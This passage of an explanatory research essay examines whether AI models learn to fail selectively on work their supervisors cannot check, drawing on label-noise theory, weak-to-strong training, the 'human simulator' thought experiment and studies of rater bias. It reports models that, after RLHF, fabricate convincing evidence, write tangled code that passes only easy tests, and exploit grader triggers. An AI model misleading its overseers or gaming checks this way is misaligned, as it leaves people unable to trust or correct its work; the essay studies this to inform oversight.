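# Can surface features make an AI model fail only where its supervisor cannot check?

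## Two explanations for errors that fall where nobody can check

Training an AI model requires a supervisor to judge the model's work. The supervisor can be a person, a weaker model or an automatic grader, and it supplies labels, preferences or rewards. Supervisors judge some work accurately and other work badly. A model can show selective failure, meaning that it is reliable on the work its supervisor judges accurately and unreliable on the rest, even though it could do better there.

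In an invented example, a research group uses one model for two jobs. When asked for a short function that sorts a list of dates, the model returns code that runs and passes its tests. When asked for a twenty-page report on whether a published experiment holds up, it returns fluent, well laid out text that omits one analysis and draws two conclusions that don't follow from the data, and it doesn't warn the reader. The model does the missing analysis correctly when given it as a separate small task. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes something similar from work with real agents.

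One explanation is that the model represents what the reader of the report will notice and takes shortcuts where the reader won't notice them. Another is that the model has no representation of the reader and has learned to answer requests for long reports in a certain style because that style scored well in training. The finished report would look the same under either explanation.

### How a supervisor's mistakes get into a model

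In the simplest kind of training, the supervisor provides an answer to each input, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more probable. Training on preferences adds a reward model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the version behind ChatGPT, in which people compare several responses to the same query, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that the reward model scores it highly. A rule can also replace the person. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) summarises reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns a reward when, for example, its final answer to a maths problem is correct. None of these procedures has any information about the quality of the work beyond the supervisor's mark.

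Marks can be wrong because tests miss some bugs or because people cannot judge the work. Burns and colleagues give the example of a person faced with a million lines of code, who cannot tell whether the program follows instructions or is safe to run. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts agree about it, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Fuzziness alone does little harm. For example, anyone can say whether a photograph shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it show one. The harm comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an aether.

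Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on flawed judgement concentrates a model's errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if the model isn't scheming. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model starts with 20 faulty answers per 100 coding questions and 20 faulty reports per 100. Tests catch 19 of the faulty answers, while a reader catches 4 of the faulty reports. If training removes exactly the faults that are caught and penalised, 1 faulty answer and 16 faulty reports remain.

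For the difference to last, though, the model has to treat the two kinds of input differently, unless the fault is one that only reports allow, such as an invented citation. There must then be some property that the model can compute from the input and that separates the two kinds, and the dispute is about what that property is.

### Checkability is a relation, and it is not difficulty

Checkability is how reliably a given supervisor can tell good work from bad on a given input, so it depends on both the supervisor and the input. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that a domain expert can supervise easily and a non-expert cannot, so the same input is more checkable for the expert. Checkability also depends on the supervisor's tools. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that an answer key makes it trivial to check a proposed answer to a competition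 maths problem, and that good test cases do the same for some code.

Tasks can also be hard to check for different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the usual division into easy- and hard-to-verify tasks to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. When checking is expensive, the developer can find out where the labels are wrong by paying for checks on a sample of cases, but this doesn't work when reviewers share a mistaken idea, because more reviewers of the same kind will repeat the mistake. A task can also look unverifiable because the attempts at it are poor. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, which compares 12 models on one research-reproduction task, the earliest models came so far from a correct result that a check would have had nothing to grade.

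Checkability is different from difficulty, whether for the model or for people. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models miss words such as "data" and "papa" in its word puzzles more than 92% of the time. People find these words easy, and anyone can see whether a proposed word fits the spelling rules. Most people cannot solve Wei's competition problem, but anyone with the answer key can mark it. Wei also notes the reverse case, an essay that takes less time to write than to fact-check.

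### Three things a model could be responding to

A surface feature, or cue, is a property of the input or output that can be read without solving the task, such as its domain, length, layout or answer format. Cues can predict labels surprisingly well. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a benchmark whose labels recorded whether pieces of code were correct. The agents worked out how to group the solutions by the language model that had written them and which groups contained more correct ones, so they could predict correctness without evaluating the code. In the opening case, the cue might be just a request for a report.

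The model could instead be responding to an internal signal that tracks its chance of success at the task. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of such signals in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They trained linear probes, simple statistical models that take a network's internal activations as input, on the activations present just before the network starts to answer. The questions came from a mathematics competition for secondary school students, so each question had a difficulty score based on student results as well as a success rate for each model. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking, the probes ranked questions by the model's own success with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64, and by difficulty for students with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87.

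Difficulty for the model and difficulty for students are separate signals. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the correlation between the probe's estimate of model difficulty and the students' difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45 as the reasoning effort rose from low to high. A baseline in the same experiment, which used a weighted count of the words in each question and had no access to the network, scored 0.72 to 0.74 at ranking questions by student difficulty. Question length scored only 0.15. Much of what people find hard can therefore be predicted from vocabulary, and a probe that finds "difficulty" inside a model may partly be finding a surface feature.

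A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it. Lugoloobi and Russell also pushed one small maths model's activations in the direction that their probe associated with easy problems. The model wrote shorter answers and got more of them right, so the direction has some influence on behaviour, at least in that model.

The remaining candidate is a supervisor model, which is an internal representation of what the supervisor knows or will notice that the model uses to choose its behaviour. Evidence for one must show both the representation and its use. A readable signal for what students find hard could help a model form such a representation, but what students find hard is not the same as what a grader will miss, and none of these experiments had a grader to exploit. Some evidence also suggests that models are poor at this sort of estimate when they have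 to make it explicitly. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models were not reliably better at estimating what students actually found difficult. Instead, the models converged on estimates that agreed with each other but differed from the students' actual difficulty. Prompting them to play a weaker student did not fix this.

Training may be unable to distinguish between three policies that fail for different reasons. Suppose the training set holds 500 short coding questions with thorough tests, which the model finds easy, and 500 requests for long reports, which the model finds hard and a hurried reader grades. One policy produces polished filler whenever the request is for a report, and works carefully otherwise. A second produces filler whenever its internal estimate of success is low, and a third whenever it predicts that the grader will miss the difference.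 All three produce the same outputs on these 1,000 inputs, so they earn the same rewards. Which policy the model learns then depends on the network's inductive bias, meaning what it learns most readily. The policies would behave differently on inputs that break the pattern in the training set: a long report that the grader can check against a key, a coding question that is hard for the model but fully covered by tests, or an easy short question from a supervisor who has no tests.

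### The human simulator

The best-known version of the supervisor-model explanation is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Under some plans, the footage shows a diamond on its pedestal only because someone has tampered with the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict that footage correctly. The developers therefore attach a second part, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers, but only for scenes simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

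Two different reporters fit those answers perfectly. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal account of the room into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the footage and the plan. People judge the training scenes correctly, so the two reporters agree there. Once the plans become too complicated for people to follow, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

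Mistakes in the training answers break the tie in favour of the human simulator, because it reproduces them while the direct translator is penalised for being right. Christiano and colleagues write in an appendix that learning the direct translator in some sense requires zero systematic error. They see some hope of handling this, and suggest penalising only answers that people confidently judge to be worse than an alternative, or discarding the few data points with outsized influence. They consider inductive bias the more fundamental obstacle.

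The argument from mistakes applies to simulators and to any other policy that reproduces the supervisor's systematic errors, including one that merely recognises the kind of scene in which people err. Christiano and colleagues do set aside one kind of switch on a surface feature, in which a reporter answers correctly unless the year is 2022 and then answers "banana". They argue that realistic regularisation (training techniques that discourage needlessly complicated solutions) would remove such reporters. That seems right for an arbitrary trigger, which adds complexity without lowering the training loss. But using a cue that marks where the labels are wrong does lower the training loss, and such a cue may well be easier to learn than a simulation of a person.

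### Weak supervisors in the laboratory

Experimenters can study a version of this problem by putting a small model in the supervisor's place. In weak-to-strong training, as Burns and colleagues set it up at OpenAI, a small model first learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples. A larger model, the student, trains on those labels, errors included. For comparison, another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels and provides a ceiling. The usual score is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

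PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If a supervisor has 60% accuracy, its student has 75% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 0. In the original experiments, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap on standard language benchmarks, but students usually recovered only about a tenth on the preference data used for ChatGPT's reward models. Wen and colleagues later used a different chat-preference dataset. They got 0.23 from the best of four earlier methods after a week of tuning, and their AI agents reached 0.97 in five days. When they tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production-scale model, the gain was within the noise.

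PGR is an average over a test set, so a student with a high score could still make all of its few remaining errors on the one type of question where the supervisor is always wrong. Burns and colleagues found that their students agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students had picked up some of the mistakes. Larger students picked up fewer. Burns and colleagues connect such copying with the human simulator, but we cannot tell from a rate of agreement whether a student represents its supervisor or has learned which inputs go with which wrong labels. They also warn that their students may have had no ready-made features for imitating a small model, whereas future models will probably have very good representations of human behaviour, so copying may be easier to avoid in these experiments than it will be later.

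### Why the answer matters

Which explanation is correct determines whether "deception" is the right word. Some researchers use "weak-to-strong deception" to describe a student model misbehaving in areas that its weak supervisor does not know. The term fits best if the behaviour depends on the student's representation of that ignorance. Even a human simulator is a doubtful case, since it repeats a person's mistaken conclusion and need not aim to produce one. A model that switches style when asked for a report has learned a bad rule from bad labels, and looking for its motives would be wasted effort.

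The choice of remedy also depends on which explanation is right. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two broad approaches. One is to train on tasks that are easier to supervise and hope that good performance carries over. The other is scalable oversight, which strengthens the supervisor, for instance by splitting a job into parts that a person can check. If a surface cue is responsible, training on a moderate number of long reports with known correct answers should help a lot, because the cue would stop predicting where errors go uncaught. A model that accurately represents what its supervisor can check could learn from the same reports only that the supervisor can now check these ones. It would improve on them but not elsewhere, and a developer who tested it on more reports of the same kind would think the problem was solved. In that case the developer has to extend what the supervisor can catch,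 or intervene on the model's representation of the supervisor. If the model is responding to its own low chance of success, rewarding it for stating what it left out would address the unflagged errors more directly than either.

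## Theory: when a supervisor's errors can be learned from a surface feature

Machine-learning theory on wrong labels, or label noise, shows when a learner that fits its labels as closely as it can will copy their mistakes. This depends less on the overall error rate than on whether the mistakes on some group of inputs tend to go in the same direction, and whether the learner uses a feature that identifies that group.

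### Kinds of label noise

Random noise gives every label the same chance of being wrong, regardless of the input or the true answer. Class-dependent noise has a separate error rate for each true answer, as when an examiner passes 10% of wrong answers but fails 2% of right ones. Theorists usually require the two rates to add up to less than 100%, as Diochnos explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026). One of the rates can therefore exceed 50%.

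Instance-dependent noise varies with the input, because labellers make more mistakes on close calls. Diochnos describes several versions. Massart noise caps the error rate on every input at some level below 50%. Tsybakov noise allows rates arbitrarily close to 50%, as long as such inputs are rare. Constant-partition noise divides the examples into a fixed number of regions and gives each its own rate, usually below 50%. But labels from a previously trained model, like those used in weak-to-strong training, can be wrong more than half the time where that model has a systematic bias.

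Noise can also depend on who supplied the label. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, describe a dataset in which each item has one labeller and each labeller makes a different pattern of mistakes, including some who give false labels on purpose. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide a person's labelling errors into those caused by the difficulty of the item, the person's stable tendencies and passing circumstances such as fatigue. They note that people tend to make more errors on longer and denser texts. The model in training usually has no record of who labelled each item, but it may have a good proxy, such as the topic when lawyers label the contracts and students label everything else.

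### What an ideal learner copies

A supervisor that accepts wrong answers when they are long has an error rate that varies both with the input and with the true answer. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, analyse this general case. Suppose a learner has to judge whether solutions are right, and its training labels are a supervisor's verdicts. Let a(x) be the chance that the supervisor rejects solution x if it is right, and b(x) the chance that it accepts x if it is wrong. Then:

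P(accepted | x) = (1 − a(x)) · P(right | x) + b(x) · P(wrong | x)

An ideal learner has unlimited data and can fit any rule. It gives each input the most probable label given the features it uses, so it accepts an input when the probability of an "accept" label given those features is above 50%.

Suppose those features include whether the solution is right. The learner then sees the supervisor accept a fraction 1 − a of right solutions and b of wrong ones. If the supervisor's error rate at each input doesn't depend on the true answer, a and b are equal there. As long as they stay below 50%, the learner accepts every right solution and rejects every wrong one, even if the error rate is 5% on some inputs and 49% on others. Menon and colleagues prove this for any learner that can use all the information in the input. But if b is above 50% on some group that the learner can recognise, the learner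 accepts every wrong solution in that group.

A learner can pick up the supervisor's errors on a group only if it can recognise the group. If two inputs look the same to the learner, it has to treat them alike, so the labels on one override or reinforce the labels on the other. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a similar summary of the theory of weak-to-strong training, in which the student inherits the parts of its supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest.

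The 50% threshold applies to questions with two possible answers. With more answers, the learner goes wrong once a single wrong label becomes more common than the right one. If errors are spread evenly over nine wrong answers, the right answer remains the most common label until the error rate reaches 90%. If the errors are all the same wrong answer, the threshold is 50% again. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) derives a tipping point of this kind and finds that it depends on how many labels the errors are spread over, not on the total number of classes.

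Diochnos gives an example with deliberate errors. The inputs are long strings of bits, and the rule to learn depends only on how many ones a string contains. An attacker picks some of those counts and flips just over half of the labels for each one. The best-fitting rule then gives the wrong answer for every string with one of those counts. The attacker can cause a 10% error rate by flipping slightly more than 5% of all labels.

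A better algorithm cannot solve this problem in general. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that learning from noisy labels alone has a worst-case error proportional to the average noise rate, and that doing better requires clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. For example, if a supervisor accepts long answers even when they are wrong, the labels fit the rule "accept right answers and long ones" better than "accept right answers", and nothing in them marks the long-answer rule as a mistake. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found, in tests on simulated control tasks, that existing denoising algorithms have difficulty detecting noise that depends on features.

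### A worked example

Suppose the training set holds 1,000 solutions to coding problems, standing in for a much larger set with the same proportions. The supervisor can check 800 of them, of which 80 are long. It cannot check the other 200, of which 160 are long. Half of the solutions are wrong in each of the four groups (long or short, checkable or uncheckable). The supervisor accepts 95% of correct solutions, whether or not it can check them. It accepts 5% of the wrong solutions it can check and 90% of those it can't. Its accuracy is therefore 95% on checkable solutions and 52.5% on uncheckable ones, where almost all of its errors are wrong solutions that it accepts.

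A learner that can tell right solutions from wrong ones and uses no other feature makes no errors. The supervisor accepted only 110 of the 500 wrong solutions (22%), so the learner rejects wrong solutions everywhere. The supervisor's bad verdicts on uncheckable work are outnumbered by its good verdicts on everything else.

Now the learner can use length as well. Of the 120 long wrong solutions, the supervisor accepted 2 of the 40 checkable ones and 72 of the 80 uncheckable ones, for a total of 74 (62%). The learner therefore accepts every long solution. It still rejects short wrong ones, because the supervisor accepted only 36 of those 380. It is wrong on 80 of the 200 uncheckable solutions and 40 of the 800 checkable ones.

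A learner that uses checkability itself in place of length accepts everything uncheckable and judges everything else correctly.

| Features the learner uses | Agreement with the supervisor's labels | Errors on checkable solutions | Errors on uncheckable solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 86.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Length only | 58.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Truth and length | 89.3% | 5% | 40% |
| Truth and checkability | 94.5% | 0% | 50% |

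The learner given only length accepts every solution, because the supervisor accepted more than half of the long ones and more than half of the short ones. It is equally bad on both. A learner fails selectively only if it can do the task and also has a feature that marks where the labels are bad.

The harm comes from the direction of the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor had the same 52.5% accuracy on uncheckable solutions but made random errors, it would accept 52.5% of the right ones and 47.5% of the wrong ones. The learner that tracks checkability would judge all of them correctly, since the first rate is above 50% and the second is below it. The learner that uses length would also make no errors, because the supervisor would have accepted only 40 of the 120 long wrong solutions.

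Both selective learners are more accurate overall than their supervisor, which scores 86.5%. The learner that uses length scores 88%, and the one that tracks checkability scores 90%. With perfect accuracy as the ceiling, their performance gap recovered is 0.11 and 0.26 respectively, so the learner whose failures are more selective gets the higher score.

### The pattern of errors that a cue leaves

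The learner that uses length and the learner that tracks checkability both perform well on checkable work and poorly on the rest. Their performance differs only when length and checkability disagree.

| Group | Number of solutions | Supervisor's errors | Learner using truth and length | Learner using truth and checkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, checkable | 720 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Long, checkable | 80 | 5% | 50% | 0% |
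| Short, uncheckable | 40 | 47.5% | 0% | 50% |
| Long, uncheckable | 160 | 47.5% | 50% | 50% |

A learner that follows a cue also fails on checkable items that carry the cue. Here it accepts all 40 long, wrong solutions that were checkable, although the supervisor rejected 38 of them. It also succeeds on uncheckable items that lack the cue. Here it rejects 20 short, wrong solutions, although the supervisor accepted 18 of them. The two learners give different verdicts on only these 60 solutions out of 1,000, so a random test set would contain few items on which they differ.

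Adding certain data also distinguishes the two learners. If we add 64 long solutions that the supervisor can check, half of them wrong, and the supervisor labels them with its usual 5% error, its acceptance rate for long wrong solutions falls from 62% to just under 50%. The learner that uses length then rejects all long wrong solutions, so its errors vanish on both checkable and uncheckable work. The learner that tracks checkability doesn't change, because the new examples provide no information about uncheckable solutions.

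This pattern can show that length is the cue, but a learner that doesn't show the pattern doesn't necessarily have a model of its supervisor. The second learner could be using another surface feature that follows checkability more closely than length does, such as whether the problem comes with a test file.

### Rewards instead of labels

In reinforcement learning, the model chooses what to produce, and some kinds of work take more effort than others. Suppose a pass from the grader is worth 1, and honest work passes 90% of the time but carries an effort penalty of 0.2. This could represent a penalty on long reasoning or attempts that run out of time. Honest work then has an average reward of 0.70. A low-effort imitation has no penalty and passes 5% of the time where tests run, but 80% of the time in prose reports. Its average reward is therefore 0.65 lower than that of honest work on tested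 code, but 0.10 higher in reports.

If tests cover 80% of the tasks, a policy that had to behave the same way everywhere would stay honest, because honest work earns 0.70 and imitation earns only 0.20. But a policy that works honestly on tested code and imitates in reports earns 0.72. The overall gain is small, but common training algorithms compare several answers to the same question, so an imitation report competes only with other versions of that report. The model only has to detect that the prompt asks for a report, without estimating what the grader will notice.

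The pass rate of good work minus the pass rate of bad work is Youden's index, or J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses J to study when learning from noisy rewards breaks down. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, explains that the learning signal scales with J when errors are random. In theory, learning slows when J is small and positive, and collapses when J is negative. In the example, J is 0.85 on tested code and 0.10 in reports. If effort didn't matter, honest work would win in both places, though more slowly in reports. It loses once the extra effort it takes, measured on the same scale, exceeds J. The 50% threshold for labels does not apply here. An imitation that passes only 30% of the time still wins if honest work passes 45% of the time but takes 0.2 more effort.

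Controlled training runs confirm that directional errors do more harm than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic with a grader whose mistakes they designed. Moderate random errors slowed training but barely changed the final result. When the grader passed any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to near zero because the models learned to write Python-like code with made-up output. In another experiment, the grader accepted wrong answers close to the true number. Accepting them on only one side of the true number led to fewer grading mistakes at the start of training than accepting them on both sides, but it produced worse models.

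These triggers are features of the answer, so a model can produce them on any question and the damage is general. Selective failure requires a grader whose weakness also depends on the question. Egashira and colleagues mention this complication of real graders but leave it out of their experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that there is still no theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors. They also conclude that a model must be able to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it. The example of the reports therefore shows only that the incentive exists. Whether the model learns the imitation depends on how often it tries it during training.

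### Where real training departs from the ideal

With finite data, random errors don't always average out. In the random version of the worked example, the supervisor accepts 47.5% of wrong uncheckable solutions. If there are only 100 of these, the supervisor accepts a majority of them by chance about 27% of the time. With 10,000, the probability is below one in a million. Large networks can also memorise individual wrong labels, as Oh, Lee and colleagues note in *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (2022), and so reproduce random errors on the training examples. How much they memorise depends on how they are trained. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping, before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors, among the existing explanations of why students outperform their teachers. Stronger regularisation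 is another explanation.

A model with limited flexibility can fail selectively even when the errors are random. Menon and colleagues work out one such case, with linear models and a simple loss function. Each example's influence on the solution is multiplied by 1 − 2f, where f is its error rate. That factor is 0.90 for an error rate of 5% and 0.05 for an error rate of 47.5%, so a reliably labelled example counts eighteen times as much as a nearly random one. If a single rule cannot fit both groups, the model will fit the group the supervisor can check.

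Supervisors can supply probabilities (soft labels) instead of verdicts, and most models output probabilities too. In the directional version of the example, the learner that tracks checkability gives right solutions a 95% chance of acceptance and wrong uncheckable ones a 90% chance. These probabilities still separate right from wrong, so a developer who accepted only solutions above 92% would make no errors. In the random version, the same cut-off would reject every right uncheckable solution, because those score 52.5%. Menon and colleagues show that under random errors only the 50% cut-off keeps its meaning. Choosing any other requires knowing how the supervisor errs, which in practice requires some trusted labels.

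Features also differ in how hard they are to learn, which the ideal learner ignores. In the worked example, adding length to the truth raises agreement with the labels by 2.8 percentage points, while adding checkability raises it by 8. Learning a model of the supervisor would be one way to get the larger gain, but a network can read length with almost no computation. Whether training finds length or checkability first depends on the network and on how long training runs. The truth is usually the hardest feature to compute. Once a learner accepts every long solution, checking whether one is right no longer changes its verdict, although it would still improve a predicted probability. Training then does little to teach the learner to evaluate long solutions, so its failures on them could come to look like inability.

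### Group proportions in weak-to-strong training

Research on shortcuts mostly concerns cues that predict the true label. In an example from Oh and colleagues, 98% of cows but only 5% of camels stand on green pasture, so a classifier that relies on the background misclassifies a cow in the desert. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study how such a correlation affects weak-to-strong training in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* They call the weak supervisor the teacher.

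In their mathematical model, each input has core features, which determine the answer, and group features, which show whether it belongs to the majority or the minority. A cow in the desert would be in the minority. The teacher's internal representation mixes the two kinds of features heavily, while the student's separates them better. The teacher learns from only a limited set of noisy labels, and the share of minority examples can differ between its data and the student's.

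Liu and colleagues derive the exact error of both models in the limit of large, high-dimensional datasets. The result is simplest when the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the teacher labels plenty of data. In the same units:

teacher's error = p + S · (minority share in the test − minority share in the teacher's data)²

student's error = 1 + S · (minority share in the student's data − minority share in the teacher's data)²

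Here p is at least 2 and grows with the number of group features that the teacher mixes into the task, and S measures how far apart the groups are. If the two training sets have the same minority share, the student's second term is zero and the student always beats its teacher, but it may not if the shares differ. For example, if the teacher's data were 40% minority, the student's data are 10% minority, and the test is balanced, the teacher's error is p + 0.01S and the student's is 1 + 0.09S. The student then does worse whenever S is greater than 12.5 × (p − 1). Extra data labelled by the same teacher cannot fix this.

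Experiments with image classifiers on four datasets showed the same pattern. Students gained more as their own data became more balanced if the teacher had learned from balanced data, but they gained most from unbalanced data if the teacher had learned from similarly unbalanced data with very few minority examples. Liu and colleagues also retrained students on the examples they were most confident about, using a loss function that tolerates wrong labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons and did not require knowing which group an example belonged to.

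Balancing the data hurt here because the extra minority pictures got their labels from a teacher that had seen few pictures like them, whereas adding long checkable solutions helped in the worked example because the verdicts on them were 95% accurate. A developer who collects more examples from a neglected group therefore also needs a supervisor that judges that group well.

The theorem covers only part of the surface-feature explanation. Its teacher errs because it has too few labels and they contain random noise. Liu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the same teacher would recover the true rule exactly, whatever the group proportions. So a feature such as the background can mark where a student's labels are poor even when nobody's errors are biased in one direction. The theorem does not apply to a supervisor that prefers long answers and would keep that preference however much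 data it had.

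## Do supervisors' errors follow length, format and domain?

In the worked example, length indicated where the supervisor's labels were bad. Real supervisors' errors may or may not follow length, or any other feature that a model can read easily, and many published measurements don't test this. A supervisor can prefer long answers, which is a bias, or judge them less accurately, which is a difference in reliability. Length indicates low checkability only if the supervisor's reliability varies with it.

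Suppose a rater marks 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each group is right. Among the short answers, the rater rejects 5 right ones and accepts 5 wrong ones. The rater is more generous with long answers, accepting all 50 right ones and 10 of the 50 wrong ones. The rater makes 10 mistakes in each group, so long answers are no harder for this rater to check, even though all the mistakes on them are wrong answers accepted. If the bias were stronger and the rater accepted 30 of the 50 wrong long answers, the rater would make 30 mistakes on long answers and so be less reliable on them.

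### Human raters before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers, and how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes that. In the question-answering task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, another small model wrote solutions to algorithmic problems. Raters had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The 35 question-answering raters were experienced readers hired online, and the 10 programming raters were students who knew Python. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had been trained with RLHF.

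The question-answering model was trained against one of two reward models. The first was trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the second on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot had shown that raters mostly write a few easy tests.

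| Task and reward | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after training | Raters' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the models were trained, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, but the models were barely more correct. The raters hadn't reduced their effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

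The new errors tend to be raters accepting wrong answers. On questions, raters went from rejecting most wrong answers before training to accepting most of them afterwards, so their error rate passed the 50% threshold at which an ideal learner starts to copy the errors.

Some of the changes after training were visible on the surface. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model used fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters gave up on reading the code and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. The model didn't need to represent the raters to do this, because handling the simple cases was enough to earn its reward. But the experiment did not measure how rater error varies with any of these features. It also provides little evidence about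 domain, because the two tasks had different raters, time limits and rewards.

### Length

Supervisors tend to prefer longer answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowdworkers rated longer answers higher until repetition became a problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar preference in models judging medical answers, comparing answers to the same question and adjusting for which model wrote them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one dataset and up to 3 places better on another.

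Supervisors who prefer longer answers can be right. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), legal annotators preferred the higher-quality output in 66.9% of comparisons, and about two thirds of the margin above chance was associated with length. But the better outputs also tended to be longer, and good legal work often needs space for edge cases.

To separate padding from quality, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to make answers wordier, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer while changing as little else as possible. People and models then chose between versions. The models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model trained on human preferences. The reward model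 had turned weak patterns in its training data into a much stronger preference that people didn't share. Adding training pairs in which the rewritten version loses reduced disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows how a preference for more informative answers, which are usually longer, produces errors when judges compare two answers about an image. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above guessing. The errors strongly favour the more informative answer, but nobody can identify the pairs where that answer is wrong without working out which answer is right.

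Evidence that supervisors are less accurate on long answers is much weaker, and studies disagree about the direction of the effect. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with a model's analysis and conclusion totalling 42 to 150 words. Seven of the conclusions were wrong. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the wrong ones in the shortest third, 54% in the middle third and 31% in the longest third. Youden's index (J) was −0.04 for short outputs, 0.35 for medium ones and 0.10 for long ones, so participants judged the shortest texts least accurately. At every length, they were more likely to accept a wrong conclusion than to reject a right one. These figures are rough because the three length bands contained only seven faulty texts between them, and even the longest text was short for model output.

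Chew and colleagues found almost no sign in their own data that longer and denser texts cause more labelling errors, although they suggest that such texts do. They analysed 3,814 labels on whether one short statement follows from another. Increasing sentence length by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of an error by 0.98 or 1.06, depending on what else the statistical model included, and word overlap had equally little effect. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. This figure is partly circular, because the ambiguity measure came from the annotations themselves, but it suggests that errors are related more to meaning than to form.

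Long material can also make people reject correct statements. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowdworkers checked short highlights against the descriptions they came from. Experts reviewed a sample of the passages marked as errors and found nothing wrong in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't find a fact quickly in a long source marked it as an error.

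*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how length affects model judges' accuracy. It uses outputs that average over 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and divides each of six datasets into quarters by length. Four strong judges generally became less accurate as outputs got longer on three of the datasets (research reports, scientific surveys, and long reasoning with a final answer). On a second set of research reports, accuracy peaked in the second quarter, and on creative writing and medical reviews it did not consistently decline.

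*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also concludes that length has no consistent effect. On one dataset, one judge's exact agreement with human scores fell from 16.4% in the shortest quarter to about 12% in the two longest quarters, but on another dataset agreement was lowest in the shortest quarter. In a small check for *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a judge was right about 92% of the time on short answers and 94% on long ones.

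Question length is no better a guide. When Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty, it tended to rank longer ones as harder, though some of these were easy for smaller models. A model that assumed its weak supervisor gets long questions wrong would often be mistaken.

### Layout and fluency

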